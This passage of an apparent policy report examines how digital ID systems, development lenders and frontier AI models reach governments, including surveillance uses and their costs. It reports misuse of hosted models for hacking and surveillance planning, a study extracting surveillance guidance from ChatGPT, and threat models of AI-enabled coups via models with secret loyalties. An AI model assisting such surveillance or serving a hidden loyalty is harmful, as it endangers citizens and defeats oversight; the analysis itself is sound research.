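Regulators seem more willing to act against companies than against their own governments. In September 2023 Kenya's data commissioner announced fines against a digital lender, a Nairobi nightclub and a school, but campaign groups and judges were the ones who stopped the state's ID systems. Misuse is also hard to detect, because copying a record leaves the original in place. Sykes thought most cases would be discovered by accident or through a whistleblower, so a low number of penalties is poor evidence that officials are obeying the law.

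### What lenders can require

A development bank can refuse to lend, set conditions before it pays, or suspend payments if the borrower breaks the agreement. Nigeria's loan is the best example here of a condition that worked, because the lenders withheld money until the country had a data protection law.

Jamaica's loan suggests that a lender can also make matters worse. The Inter-American Development Bank approved it for a compulsory system that the Supreme Court later found unconstitutional, and the bank's deadline seems to have shortened the debate. The bank's *Implementation of the National Identification System (NIDS) for Economic Growth* puts the project in category C, for projects likely to cause "minimal or no" environmental and related social harm. That rating may be accurate for those harms, but it is a poor guide to the risks of a compulsory biometric database.

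The project's design changed because the court and parliament required it, and the IDB kept financing the project after the ruling. The project was still buying equipment in December 2025, eight years after approval.

The World Bank can stop lending over human rights. It paused new loans to Uganda in August 2023 because of a law that punished homosexuality, and resumed them in 2025. That decision was unrelated to Uganda's ID system, and no comparable suspension over a digital ID or a welfare registry is widely known.

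People harmed by a project can complain to the lender's complaints body, such as the World Bank's Inspection Panel or its equivalent at the IDB. These bodies investigate whether the bank followed its own rules. They can't overrule a government or cancel a loan, but their findings may persuade the bank's directors to act. Neither has a well-known finding on digital ID. Someone refused aid because they had no ID number would have to trace the refusal to a mistake by the bank, which is difficult when a ministry began requiring the number years after the bank approved the loan.

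Chinese credit may weaken lenders' bargaining power by giving governments another source of money. Diego Hernandez's *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017) examined African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to loans for countries that China was assisting. This is consistent with the Bank competing for borrowers. But counting conditions doesn't distinguish strict ones from trivial ones, and most of these concerned economic policy, not privacy.

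Nigeria is a counterexample, because the World Bank and its partners insisted on a data protection law even though the country had borrowed from China for its police network. But Chinese credit for cameras may be a poor substitute for a loan that pays for mass ID enrolment. A better test would compare the privacy conditions on similar ID loans between countries that had a Chinese offer for the same system and countries that did not.

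### Does an early challenge work better?

Campaigners have good reason to challenge a system before it operates, when the government has spent less on it, fewer people depend on it and there is no database to delete.

| System | Stage when challengers won or obtained a halt | Immediate result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica's 2017 ID | Law passed but not in force | Struck down | Voluntary ID, later required for hurricane relief |
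| India's Aadhaar | About 1.2 billion people enrolled | Narrowed | Some private use restored |
| Kenya's Huduma Namba | Mass enrolment finished, cards being issued | Card rollout stopped | Replaced by Maisha Namba |
| Kenya's Maisha Namba | Start of the rollout | Paused twice | Resumed both times |
| Costa Rica's data unit | Already handling data | Closed | No widely reported successor |

Jamaica and India offer only limited support for the claim. Judges in the two countries considered similar objections within seven months of each other, and Jamaica's system, which had not started, fared worse. But Sykes listed more than a dozen other differences between the two laws. India had not threatened anyone with prosecution for failing to enrol, and its government had given the court far more evidence than Jamaica's had. Jamaica's law might therefore have failed even if a million people had already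 enrolled.

The other cases count against the claim. Huduma Namba and Costa Rica's unit were under way when opponents stopped them, and Mauritius was already storing fingerprints when its court objected. Maisha Namba's opponents acted at the start but won only short delays.

The outcome of a challenge seems to depend more on what people would lose if the system stopped than on how old the system is. An early challenge usually helps because few people rely on a new system yet. But Kenya's government tied Maisha Namba to ordinary identity cards from the beginning, so even an early halt left hundreds of thousands of people waiting for cards. Opponents might therefore do better to insist that the old ID stay valid while the courts consider the new one.

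Going to court early also has a disadvantage, because judges can't assess rules that nobody has written. Sykes declined to strike down the Jamaican authority's power to set a data-sharing policy because no policy existed yet. A court that hears a case later can examine how officials use the system, though by then the harm may be harder to reverse.

All these cases come from countries where people can sue the government and expect it to obey the judge, at least for a time. This fits Carter and Carter's finding that courts, media and civil society seem to limit digital repression in democracies. It also makes the sample misleading, because where judges depend on the president, people may never file a case, and an early challenge that fails may leave no public record. We therefore know little about whether the timing of a challenge matters where checks on the government are weak. A lender's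 conditions could still have some effect there, but mainly before the government receives the money.

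## How frontier AI is reaching governments

A company that sells a camera network has little control over it once the police have the equipment, but a company that hosts an AI model on its own or a cloud provider's computers can refuse a single request or close a customer's account. Governments can also get frontier AI in forms that leave the supplier with much less control, or none. By late 2026, they had four channels for getting it.

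| Channel | Who pays | Who runs the model | Who can switch it off | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The agency, by subscription or usage | The AI company or a cloud provider | The company, or the US government through it | Usually the requests and answers |
| Package of chips, data centre, models and services | The buyer, sometimes with investors or US government credit | A local or American operator | The operator and the model's owner; Washington can stop new chips | Depends on the contract |
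| Open-weight model | The agency, for computers and staff | The agency or its contractor | Nobody abroad, once it is running | Nothing |
| Model added to a police, filtering or ID system | The agency, as an upgrade | Usually the agency, with the vendor's help | The vendor if it hosts the model, otherwise the agency | Everything or nothing, depending on where the model runs |

### Hosted models and their rules

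A ministry can use a hosted model without owning any AI chips, since its staff or software send requests to it over the internet. OpenAI normally keeps requests from business software for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers can arrange for it to store nothing. A police force with that arrangement would be harder to catch breaking the rules.

Those rules restrict much of what this kind of customer might want. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid building face recognition databases without people's consent, identifying people in public in real time for the police, and scoring people on their social behaviour. National security work needs the company's approval. Anthropic's policy from the same period forbids predictive policing, tracking people without their consent, and finding content for a government to censor, though the company can make exceptions for selected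 government agencies.

Both companies publish reports on users they have caught misusing their models. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and OpenAI found no sign that its models powered it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that someone else had used ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn police about the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone built the system.

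A model's refusal to help doesn't necessarily stop an operation. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Hacking is another risk. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

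The companies investigated these cases themselves and chose which to publish, so the reports can't show how common misuse is. The reports also concentrate on users in China, where neither company offers its services. The companies may be less suspicious of a paying ministry in a friendly country.

Microsoft's experience in Israel shows how a cloud company can miss what a government customer is doing. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The company said it had examined its own business records and not the customer's data, so it seems to have learned of the surveillance from journalists. The Guardian reported that the agency moved the recordings elsewhere within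 days of the first article, so it probably still had them when Microsoft disabled the services.

Large customers can also press an AI company to change its rules. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Few foreign ministries have that much leverage, but a state that also invests in an AI company may have some.

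### American packages for export

The American AI Exports Program offers AI as a turnkey system. President Trump ordered it on 23 July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In April 2026, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to put together packages for American officials to present to foreign buyers. Each package had to include hardware, data, models, security and applications. Chinese companies and technology are not allowed, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

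Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in November. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Salesforce's group, for example, offers the company's cloud system, data management software, and AI agents that can run on models from Salesforce or other companies. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

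The US Department of Commerce calls the packages a "menu" for foreign buyers. Governments can order from the 33 groups on it, but a group's inclusion doesn't mean that any government has bought from it. From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without having to offer every layer. A company could therefore seek US government support to sell one AI application to one interior ministry.

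The buyer pays, but the programme can refer chosen packages for federal financing (Pillsbury, 2026). This partly resembles the Chinese loans for safe city systems, although a referral is not a loan. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If so, it will speed up sales without much changing which governments get the technology.

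### OpenAI and the Gulf

OpenAI's programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, helps them build data centres and adapts its products to local needs. Both OpenAI and the governments pay, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. OpenAI presents the programme as "democratic AI", which it says includes "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Its first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose rulers are not elected.

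OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the Emirati company G42 and the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the partners. The UAE would use OpenAI's tools in government, health care and education, and invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports new agreements in November 2026 that cover public-sector uses. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. While Nigeria owes money to the Chinese bank that financed its cameras, a Gulf customer may own part of its supplier, which could make OpenAI slower to cut it off.

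Supporters of the deal can reply that the UAE would otherwise have bought from China, and that a hosted American model at least comes with rules against surveillance. That defence depends on whether OpenAI can see how Emirati agencies use its models, which OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement.

Construction is further along than government use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42 has completed the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity. This counts as installation in the stages used for camera networks. Saudi Arabia has reached operation, according to its suppliers. *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026) carries their statement that a system of AMD chips is live and serving customers of Humain, which the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns. The suppliers don't say whether those customers include the police.

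Qatar's deal is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce promised, in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. A state company, QAI, may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal limits physical and remote access, requires operators to know who their customers are, and puts American officials in charge of checking. These rules should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips secretly. But a Qatari ministry would presumably pass the identity check, because it is a known and permitted customer.

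Washington's influence over Gulf data centres comes mainly from its control of future deliveries. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues for making those requirements public. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE's government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips.

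This treatment ends for the two companies on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau issues a further notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. If it ended, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would presumably keep working, as Western network equipment did in Russia. OpenAI could also withdraw its models, but the operator might be able to load open-weight models onto the same chips instead.

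### Open-weight models

A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on computers with no connection to the internet. The developer then can't see the requests or cut off access, and may not know that the government has the model. The government has to pay for the computers, electricity and engineers, but it needs no contract with the developer.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. The best open-weight models trail the best American ones by some months, but *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima, 2026) describes the gap between Chinese and American AI as effectively closed earlier in the year. Both descriptions can be right, because a delay of a few months may make little difference to test scores.

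For most police work the delay hardly matters. Transcribing calls, translating messages and sorting posts by subject don't require the newest model, so an agency several months behind can still do them. The delay matters more for difficult tasks such as finding unknown flaws in a phone's software.

Running a large model takes far fewer chips than the Gulf data centres will hold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes). Newer models may need more, and a busy agency would want several servers. But an intelligence unit with a few hundred analysts does not need the tens of thousands of chips in a Gulf data centre, which are for training models or serving millions of people.

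A developer can influence what an open-weight model can do only before releasing it, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. A licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce afterwards. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not take the model back.

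Model weights can also carry Chinese political views. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has released models that repeat Beijing's position on subjects such as Taiwan. Users can remove much of this by training the models further, as the American company Perplexity did with one DeepSeek model in February 2025. A government that adopts a Chinese model is therefore less tied to China's choices than a customer of Geedge, whose firewall depends on updates from Chinese engineers.

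### Adding a model to an existing system

Many governments have cameras, phone records and ID databases but too few staff to use them fully. The journalist Khalid Bencherif argues in Global Voices that AI turns these "dormant files into a queryable archive". With existing technology, an officer can ask in ordinary language for everyone who crossed a certain border twice in March and owns a white van. A language model turns the request into a database query and summarises the results. Officers no longer need to know how to write queries, but the agency still has to connect the databases first.

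Video search works by turning images and words into comparable lists of numbers, called vectors. A model trained on captioned pictures gives each frame of video a vector v and the officer's description a vector q. The software then calculates how closely the two point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

The software shows the frames with the highest scores. Someone who searches for "man with a red backpack" will get many men with red backpacks, so the software helps officers find candidates but doesn't establish who they are. Hikvision introduced recorders with this kind of search in 2025. This kind of search can work with a fairly small model, so a police force may get much of the benefit without frontier AI.

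Language models could make an even greater difference to monitoring what people write. Suppose a country's users publish a million posts a day, of which 1,000 call for a protest, and a model catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest (both rates are invented). The model would pass 900 real calls and about 10,000 harmless posts to the police. Officers would have about 11,000 posts to read instead of a million, but more than nine in ten of them would be harmless. Where nobody can challenge the police, the people who wrote those harmless posts may suffer for it.

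Western vendors are adding AI models to their products too. Cellebrite announced in February 2025 that generative AI in its evidence software could summarise conversations from seized phones. Palantir's AIP, launched in 2023, connects language models to a customer's records and can run on networks cut off from the internet. These announcements show what is on sale but not which governments have it, so they don't establish whether Bahrain or Myanmar, both past customers of Cellebrite, has the new feature.

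### American controls on chips and models

The newest control applies to rented computing power. American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes ("Country Group D:5"), including China. Data centres that already supply such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

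The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file reports. The dangers the Bureau mentions include weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls depend on where a company is based or where the chips are going, so they would not normally affect a friendly government that uses its own data centre to watch its citizens.

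The rule also cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. It may slow the release of new ones, because Chinese developers train models partly on rented chips. Governments that rely on Chinese open-weight models would then fall further behind the frontier, but they would keep the abilities they already had.

Washington can also hold back or withdraw finished models in practice. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is explicitly not a licensing system, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

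A foreign ministry can therefore lose access to a hosted American model for 19 days because of a decision in which neither the ministry nor the supplier had much say. The same power could in principle cut off a government that abuses a model. But the withdrawal in June wasn't about a foreign customer's human rights record, and it gave governments everywhere a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

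### What governments are known to be doing

Much of the best evidence of frontier AI in states with weak checks comes from China, which produces the technology rather than buying it. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "AI employees", based on DeepSeek's models, to process documents and residents' requests. They are in use, but the evidence for how well they work comes mainly from the district itself.

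The evidence on censorship is more troubling but less complete. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 texts that someone had assembled so that a language model could detect sensitive content. The texts included complaints about police extorting business owners and about rural poverty. A reference to "public opinion work", a Chinese official term for censorship and propaganda, suggests a government purpose. But nobody has identified the database's owner or shown that the system went into service.

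In the UAE, Abu Dhabi's app for government services, TAMM, has an AI assistant that uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. It helps residents with tasks such as renewing licences and paying fines, so it is another system already in use in a country with weak checks. Public accounts of the assistant are about convenience, not policing. There is no well-documented case of a frontier model deciding who receives welfare benefits in a country with weak checks.

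Bencherif writes that Chinese open models are making surveillance in African cities much cheaper, but names no city or agency that uses one. The camera systems in the Institute of Development Studies' survey rely mainly on face and number-plate recognition, neither of which needs a large language model. Ninsiima finds that Chinese open-weight models are popular with software developers in Uganda, Kenya and Nigeria, who adapt them because they lack the computing power and data to build their own. The governments of all three countries have bought Chinese camera systems. They could hire local developers with the skills to adapt these models, but there is no public evidence yet that their police have done so.

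## Will frontier AI spread in the same way?

A camera network needs a contractor, years of building work and often a foreign loan, whereas a police force that already has suitable servers can download an open-weight model in a day. Researchers disagree about how much this difference will matter. Some expect finance and local politics to decide which governments adopt frontier AI, as they did with cameras. Others expect it to spread faster and do more harm, while a third group thinks slow institutions or powerful suppliers will hold it back.

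### Why the old pattern might continue

Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, expects the spread of new Chinese surveillance technologies to depend on local demand, politics and affordability, and on what Chinese companies want to sell. The best reason to expect the same of frontier AI is that a model is only one part of a working system. A ministry also has to connect its databases, buy computers and train its officers. The company that maintains the police command centre can sell all of this as an upgrade, with a loan if the buyer needs one. Courts and the press would restrain some governments but not others, as Carter and Carter found with Huawei's technology.

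Weber also describes how Uganda, Zimbabwe and other poor countries bought Chinese surveillance equipment, contrary to a 2019 forecast. Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole had argued that the equipment would cost too much for most governments, which would copy Russia's cheaper methods, such as restrictive laws and pressure on internet companies. Chinese suppliers helped buyers with free trials, subsidised prices and state loans, and Ecuador got its system in a deal that involved oil exports. A high price may therefore do little to stop a government that badly wants AI.

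### Why it might spread faster and do more harm

Feldstein and Joshi argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that the falling cost of running advanced models makes them affordable for states with less money and skill. Open weights add to this effect because copying them costs almost nothing. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, according to a state news agency report published by Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Students and companies download models too, so this figure indicates how available the models are, not how many governments use them.

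Feldstein and Joshi also report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and consider AI a big factor. But the score covers internet shutdowns and disinformation as well as surveillance. A government can shut down the internet without AI, so the average alone can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

The same technology also helps a government's opponents. Feldstein and Joshi mention young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh who organised on social media and forced their leaders from office. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as the only means activists have of fighting authoritarian rule. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption that AI favours autocracies. However, an activist with the same model as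 the police still cannot access phone records or arrest anyone.

### Why it might spread slowly or stay under control

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology itself will. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), saying that adoption lags far behind invention, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

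This argument applies only partly to governments with weak checks. Hospitals adopt new technology slowly because regulators and courts can punish them for harming patients. A police force that nobody can sue has less reason to wait. But it may still have incompatible databases, untrained officers and officials who fear for their jobs, which cause delays under any political system.

The argument for control is that few companies can build frontier models. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) points out that most autocracies will have to rent them from abroad. Much of the UAE's AI programme, for example, is based on a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, and American law will apply to both companies.

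But slow adoption doesn't imply control, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Huxiu's *Kimi K3领衔开源突围* (2026), a Chinese digest of an Atlantic Council article, argues that controls relying on chips and data flows fail when models run locally. It says more than 30 laptop models due in autumn 2026 could run AI models with about 120 billion parameters. The strongest open-weight models need far more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill three of the eight-chip servers that could hold Kimi K2. Scarce computing power is therefore a bigger obstacle to running the best models than to translating messages.

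China could also restrict the supply of its models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicts that the strongest Chinese models won't remain free to download. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing hasn't decided, because Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both openness and "controllability". If Fedasiuk is right, foreign governments may depend on a Chinese company for better models, which would give China more control over the technology.

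### Will unrest still raise demand?

Rulers who feel threatened want to know more about their opponents. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Frontier AI is unlikely to make rulers feel less threatened.

With frontier AI, governments could move much faster from fearing a threat to using a new system against it. After the Westgate attack, Kenya took about seven months to choose a supplier and roughly two more years to get its network in place. A ministry that already had servers and connected databases could start using a new model while the protests that alarmed it were still going on. If its records were on paper or in separate systems, the protests might well be over before the model was useful.

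Researchers may also find it harder to see the effect of unrest on adoption. A ministry that already has a model can respond to protests by using it more, without signing a new contract that researchers could count. Governments want frontier AI for many other reasons, including economic growth and cheaper administration, so unrest may explain a smaller share of adoption even if it remains a strong motive for the police.

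### Will cheap loans still matter?

Cheap loans let governments spread a large cost over many years, so they should still matter for a national data centre. They matter much less for a police unit that needs a few servers or a ministry that pays a monthly fee for a hosted model. Kenya bought its police network without a Chinese state loan, so credit was not essential even for cameras.

Free trials may become more important than loans, because a supplier can start a trial of a hosted model just by opening an account, without putting up poles as it would for a camera network. Once officials have built their daily work around the service, the government may be locked in even if it never borrowed anything.

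### Can a government still replace its supplier?

Pakistan replaced Sandvine's filter easily because rival products existed and it could reuse much of the old equipment. A hosted model, by contrast, stops working as soon as the company closes the account. But several AI companies accept requests in nearly the same format, so engineers may need only days to connect a replacement and some weeks to test it.

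Even a short loss of access can be dangerous for a ruler. If the police lose their model during an attempted coup, a substitute two weeks later won't help much. The risk grows with the amount of work a government hands over to AI. According to Gunitsky, the UAE's prime minister announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Being cut off from a foreign model would do far more damage to such a government than to one that uses AI to draft letters.

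Gunitsky adds that rulers have often chosen foreign guards, as the Byzantine emperors did, to protect themselves from coups. Foreign engineers may likewise be safer than local ones because they have no local faction to put in power. A ruler who fears local officers more than the US government might accept the risk of losing access to a hosted model.

### Can AI make up for missing skills?

Frontier AI could supply some of the skilled labour that many buyers of surveillance systems lacked. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT directly for help with surveillance 55 times and got usable guidance in 33 cases. The answers covered hardware design, ways to profile a person, and code for monitoring. This suggests that a hosted model's rules may not prevent an officer from getting such help by asking for it. But the researchers did not test whether an officer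 without training could use the answers to build a working system.

The saving on routine reading is easier to estimate. Suppose an agency wants to sort a million social media posts a day, each about 100 words long. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling text for OpenAI. The table uses the higher wage and assumes a person can sort 200 posts an hour. For the AI model, it uses the price DeepSeek charged for V3.2 in late 2025. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The table allows 500 tokens for each post with its instructions and 20 for the answer.

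| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per day | 5,000 hours | 500 million tokens read, 20 million written |
| Price | $2 an hour | $0.28 per million tokens read, $0.42 per million written |
| Cost per day | $10,000 | $148 |
| Cost per year | $3.65 million | $54,000 |

The model is about 67 times cheaper, even though the assumptions favour the human readers. Some workers told Time that they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that pace, human readers would cost at least seven times as much as in the table. Model prices have probably also fallen since 2025.

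An intelligence agency may not want to send its files to DeepSeek, but it could run the model on its own servers. If it bought three servers for $300,000 each (an assumed price) and replaced them every four years, the hardware would cost $225,000 a year. Electricity and engineers would add to that, but the total could still be well below the cost of employing people to read the files.

These figures leave out the difficulty of getting the data. Public posts are easy to collect, but encrypted messages require spyware or a seized phone. The figures also leave out errors. With the error rates assumed earlier for a model that looks for calls to protest, the agency would get 10,890 flagged posts a day, most of them harmless. If officers spent half an hour on each one to find out who wrote it and decide what to do, they would need 5,445 hours a day, more than it would take to read all one million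 posts by hand. Human readers would flag harmless posts too, but automating the reading does little to help an agency that is short of investigators.

### How much do false alarms matter?

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes such errors as a fundamental limit. It gives the example of a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. The system would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. The government can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real threats.

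They argue that more computing power can't change this arithmetic. But a more accurate model would make the trade-off much less severe, even though it wouldn't remove it. At 99.99 per cent accuracy the same scan would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for a small unit to check. Their more convincing argument is that such accuracy may be impossible, because people who know the police are watching change their slang, leave their phones at home or stop posting.

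Repression can also make a model's training data less informative, because people who are afraid hide their opinions. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of Eddie Yang's paper on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Using an experiment and censorship data from China, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more repression. A model trained on text from all over the world may be less affected than one trained only on a country's censored posts, but it still can't detect opinions that nobody writes down.

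Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that innocent people questioned by the police can become opponents, so false alarms can matter even to a ruler who does not care how many innocent people are questioned. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls fed the nationwide protests that November, and the government relaxed its Covid rules within weeks. Most of that anger probably came from the lockdowns themselves, so the case is only modest evidence that false alarms create opponents.

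False alarms matter least when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known people and help officers sort leads. Uganda's police were already targeting Bobi Wine and needed only to get into his messages. A government can do great harm this way without predicting who will become a dissident.

### Could AI help a few people hold power alone?

Officials and soldiers can refuse orders, and their refusal has often limited what a ruler could do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit by doing the work of officials and soldiers. They describe three ways a small group might then seize power. A leader could deploy AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that other people then use. Or a small group could have sole access to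 AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and strategy.

Sole access is mainly a danger in countries that build frontier AI, since a government that imports a model usually has the same one as many others. Obedient AI systems are a danger anywhere. The possibility of a secret loyalty could deter a ruler from buying a foreign model at all, because he or she may be unable to tell whether it has one. That suspicion could slow the spread of AI in armies and intelligence services more than in welfare offices.

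Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier describe less dramatic uses. Rulers often prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, so their states are badly run. AI could help rulers watch competent officials more closely, or it could replace those officials. China tried closer monitoring with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement. Catching embezzlers benefits the public, but the same method could find an official who leaks documents to a journalist. Nagawa warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that autocrats could use AI to root out bureaucrats who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate.

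Critics doubt that a ruler can do without people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even human-level AI promises a truly post-human bureaucracy. Gunitsky thinks rulers would come to depend on a few engineers, who could delay an alert or hide a threat without the leadership noticing. Lian adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who make arrests can still disobey. The history of Zero Trust supports the critics, since local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

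These objections are strong for current systems, but they hold only while AI still needs human engineers and police work still needs human officers. Gunitsky assumes that the systems will need staff for the foreseeable future, but reports that a prominent AI researcher expects them to become fully autonomous soon. Even without full autonomy, a ruler who needs 500 loyal people is harder to restrain than one who needs 50,000.

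This disagreement also affects how people judge open weights. Making models widely available helps if the main danger is that one group will have far better AI than everyone else, but makes things worse if the main danger is a police force whose access to AI nobody can cut off. The second danger is more relevant to governments with weak checks, because they already control the police and few of them are close to having the world's best AI to themselves.

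### Will courts and the press still limit the harm?

Checks on earlier systems worked when somebody noticed a problem and could make the government respond. A language model on a police server is harder to notice than a national ID or a street camera. People may never learn that it selected their messages, so they may not bring a case, even where courts would rule against the police. The supplier of a hosted model could notice misuse, though Microsoft's experience in Israel suggests it may not.

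In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, face recognition vans in Britain and a predictive policing platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found weak rules, safeguards that existed mainly on paper, and staff who did not carry out the required human checks. They had expected the features that enable abuse to differ greatly between political systems.

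This is consistent with Carter and Carter's results, because two countries can have equally poor safeguards in their software while only one has judges who will release a wrongly arrested protester. The six cases were chosen partly because public information about them was available, so they can't show how common these failures are. But they suggest that a rule requiring a human to approve each AI decision will protect few people if the human approves everything.

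### Early signs to look for

The continuity view would gain support if most police forces got frontier AI as an upgrade from their existing vendor, and if governments without finance or a strong local reason to buy did not adopt it. If this view is right, repression should also increase mainly where checks are weak. A list of signed contracts would not be enough to test this, because it would leave out governments that downloaded a model.

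The clearest evidence of faster and more harmful spread would be a poor country's police running an open-weight model without foreign technicians and using it to arrest critics. Another sign would be an agency using recordings or phone records it had previously neglected, without hiring more staff. In autocracies, the effects of Huawei's technology appeared after one or two years, so a rise in arrests within a few months of installing a model would suggest that AI had removed some of the usual delay.

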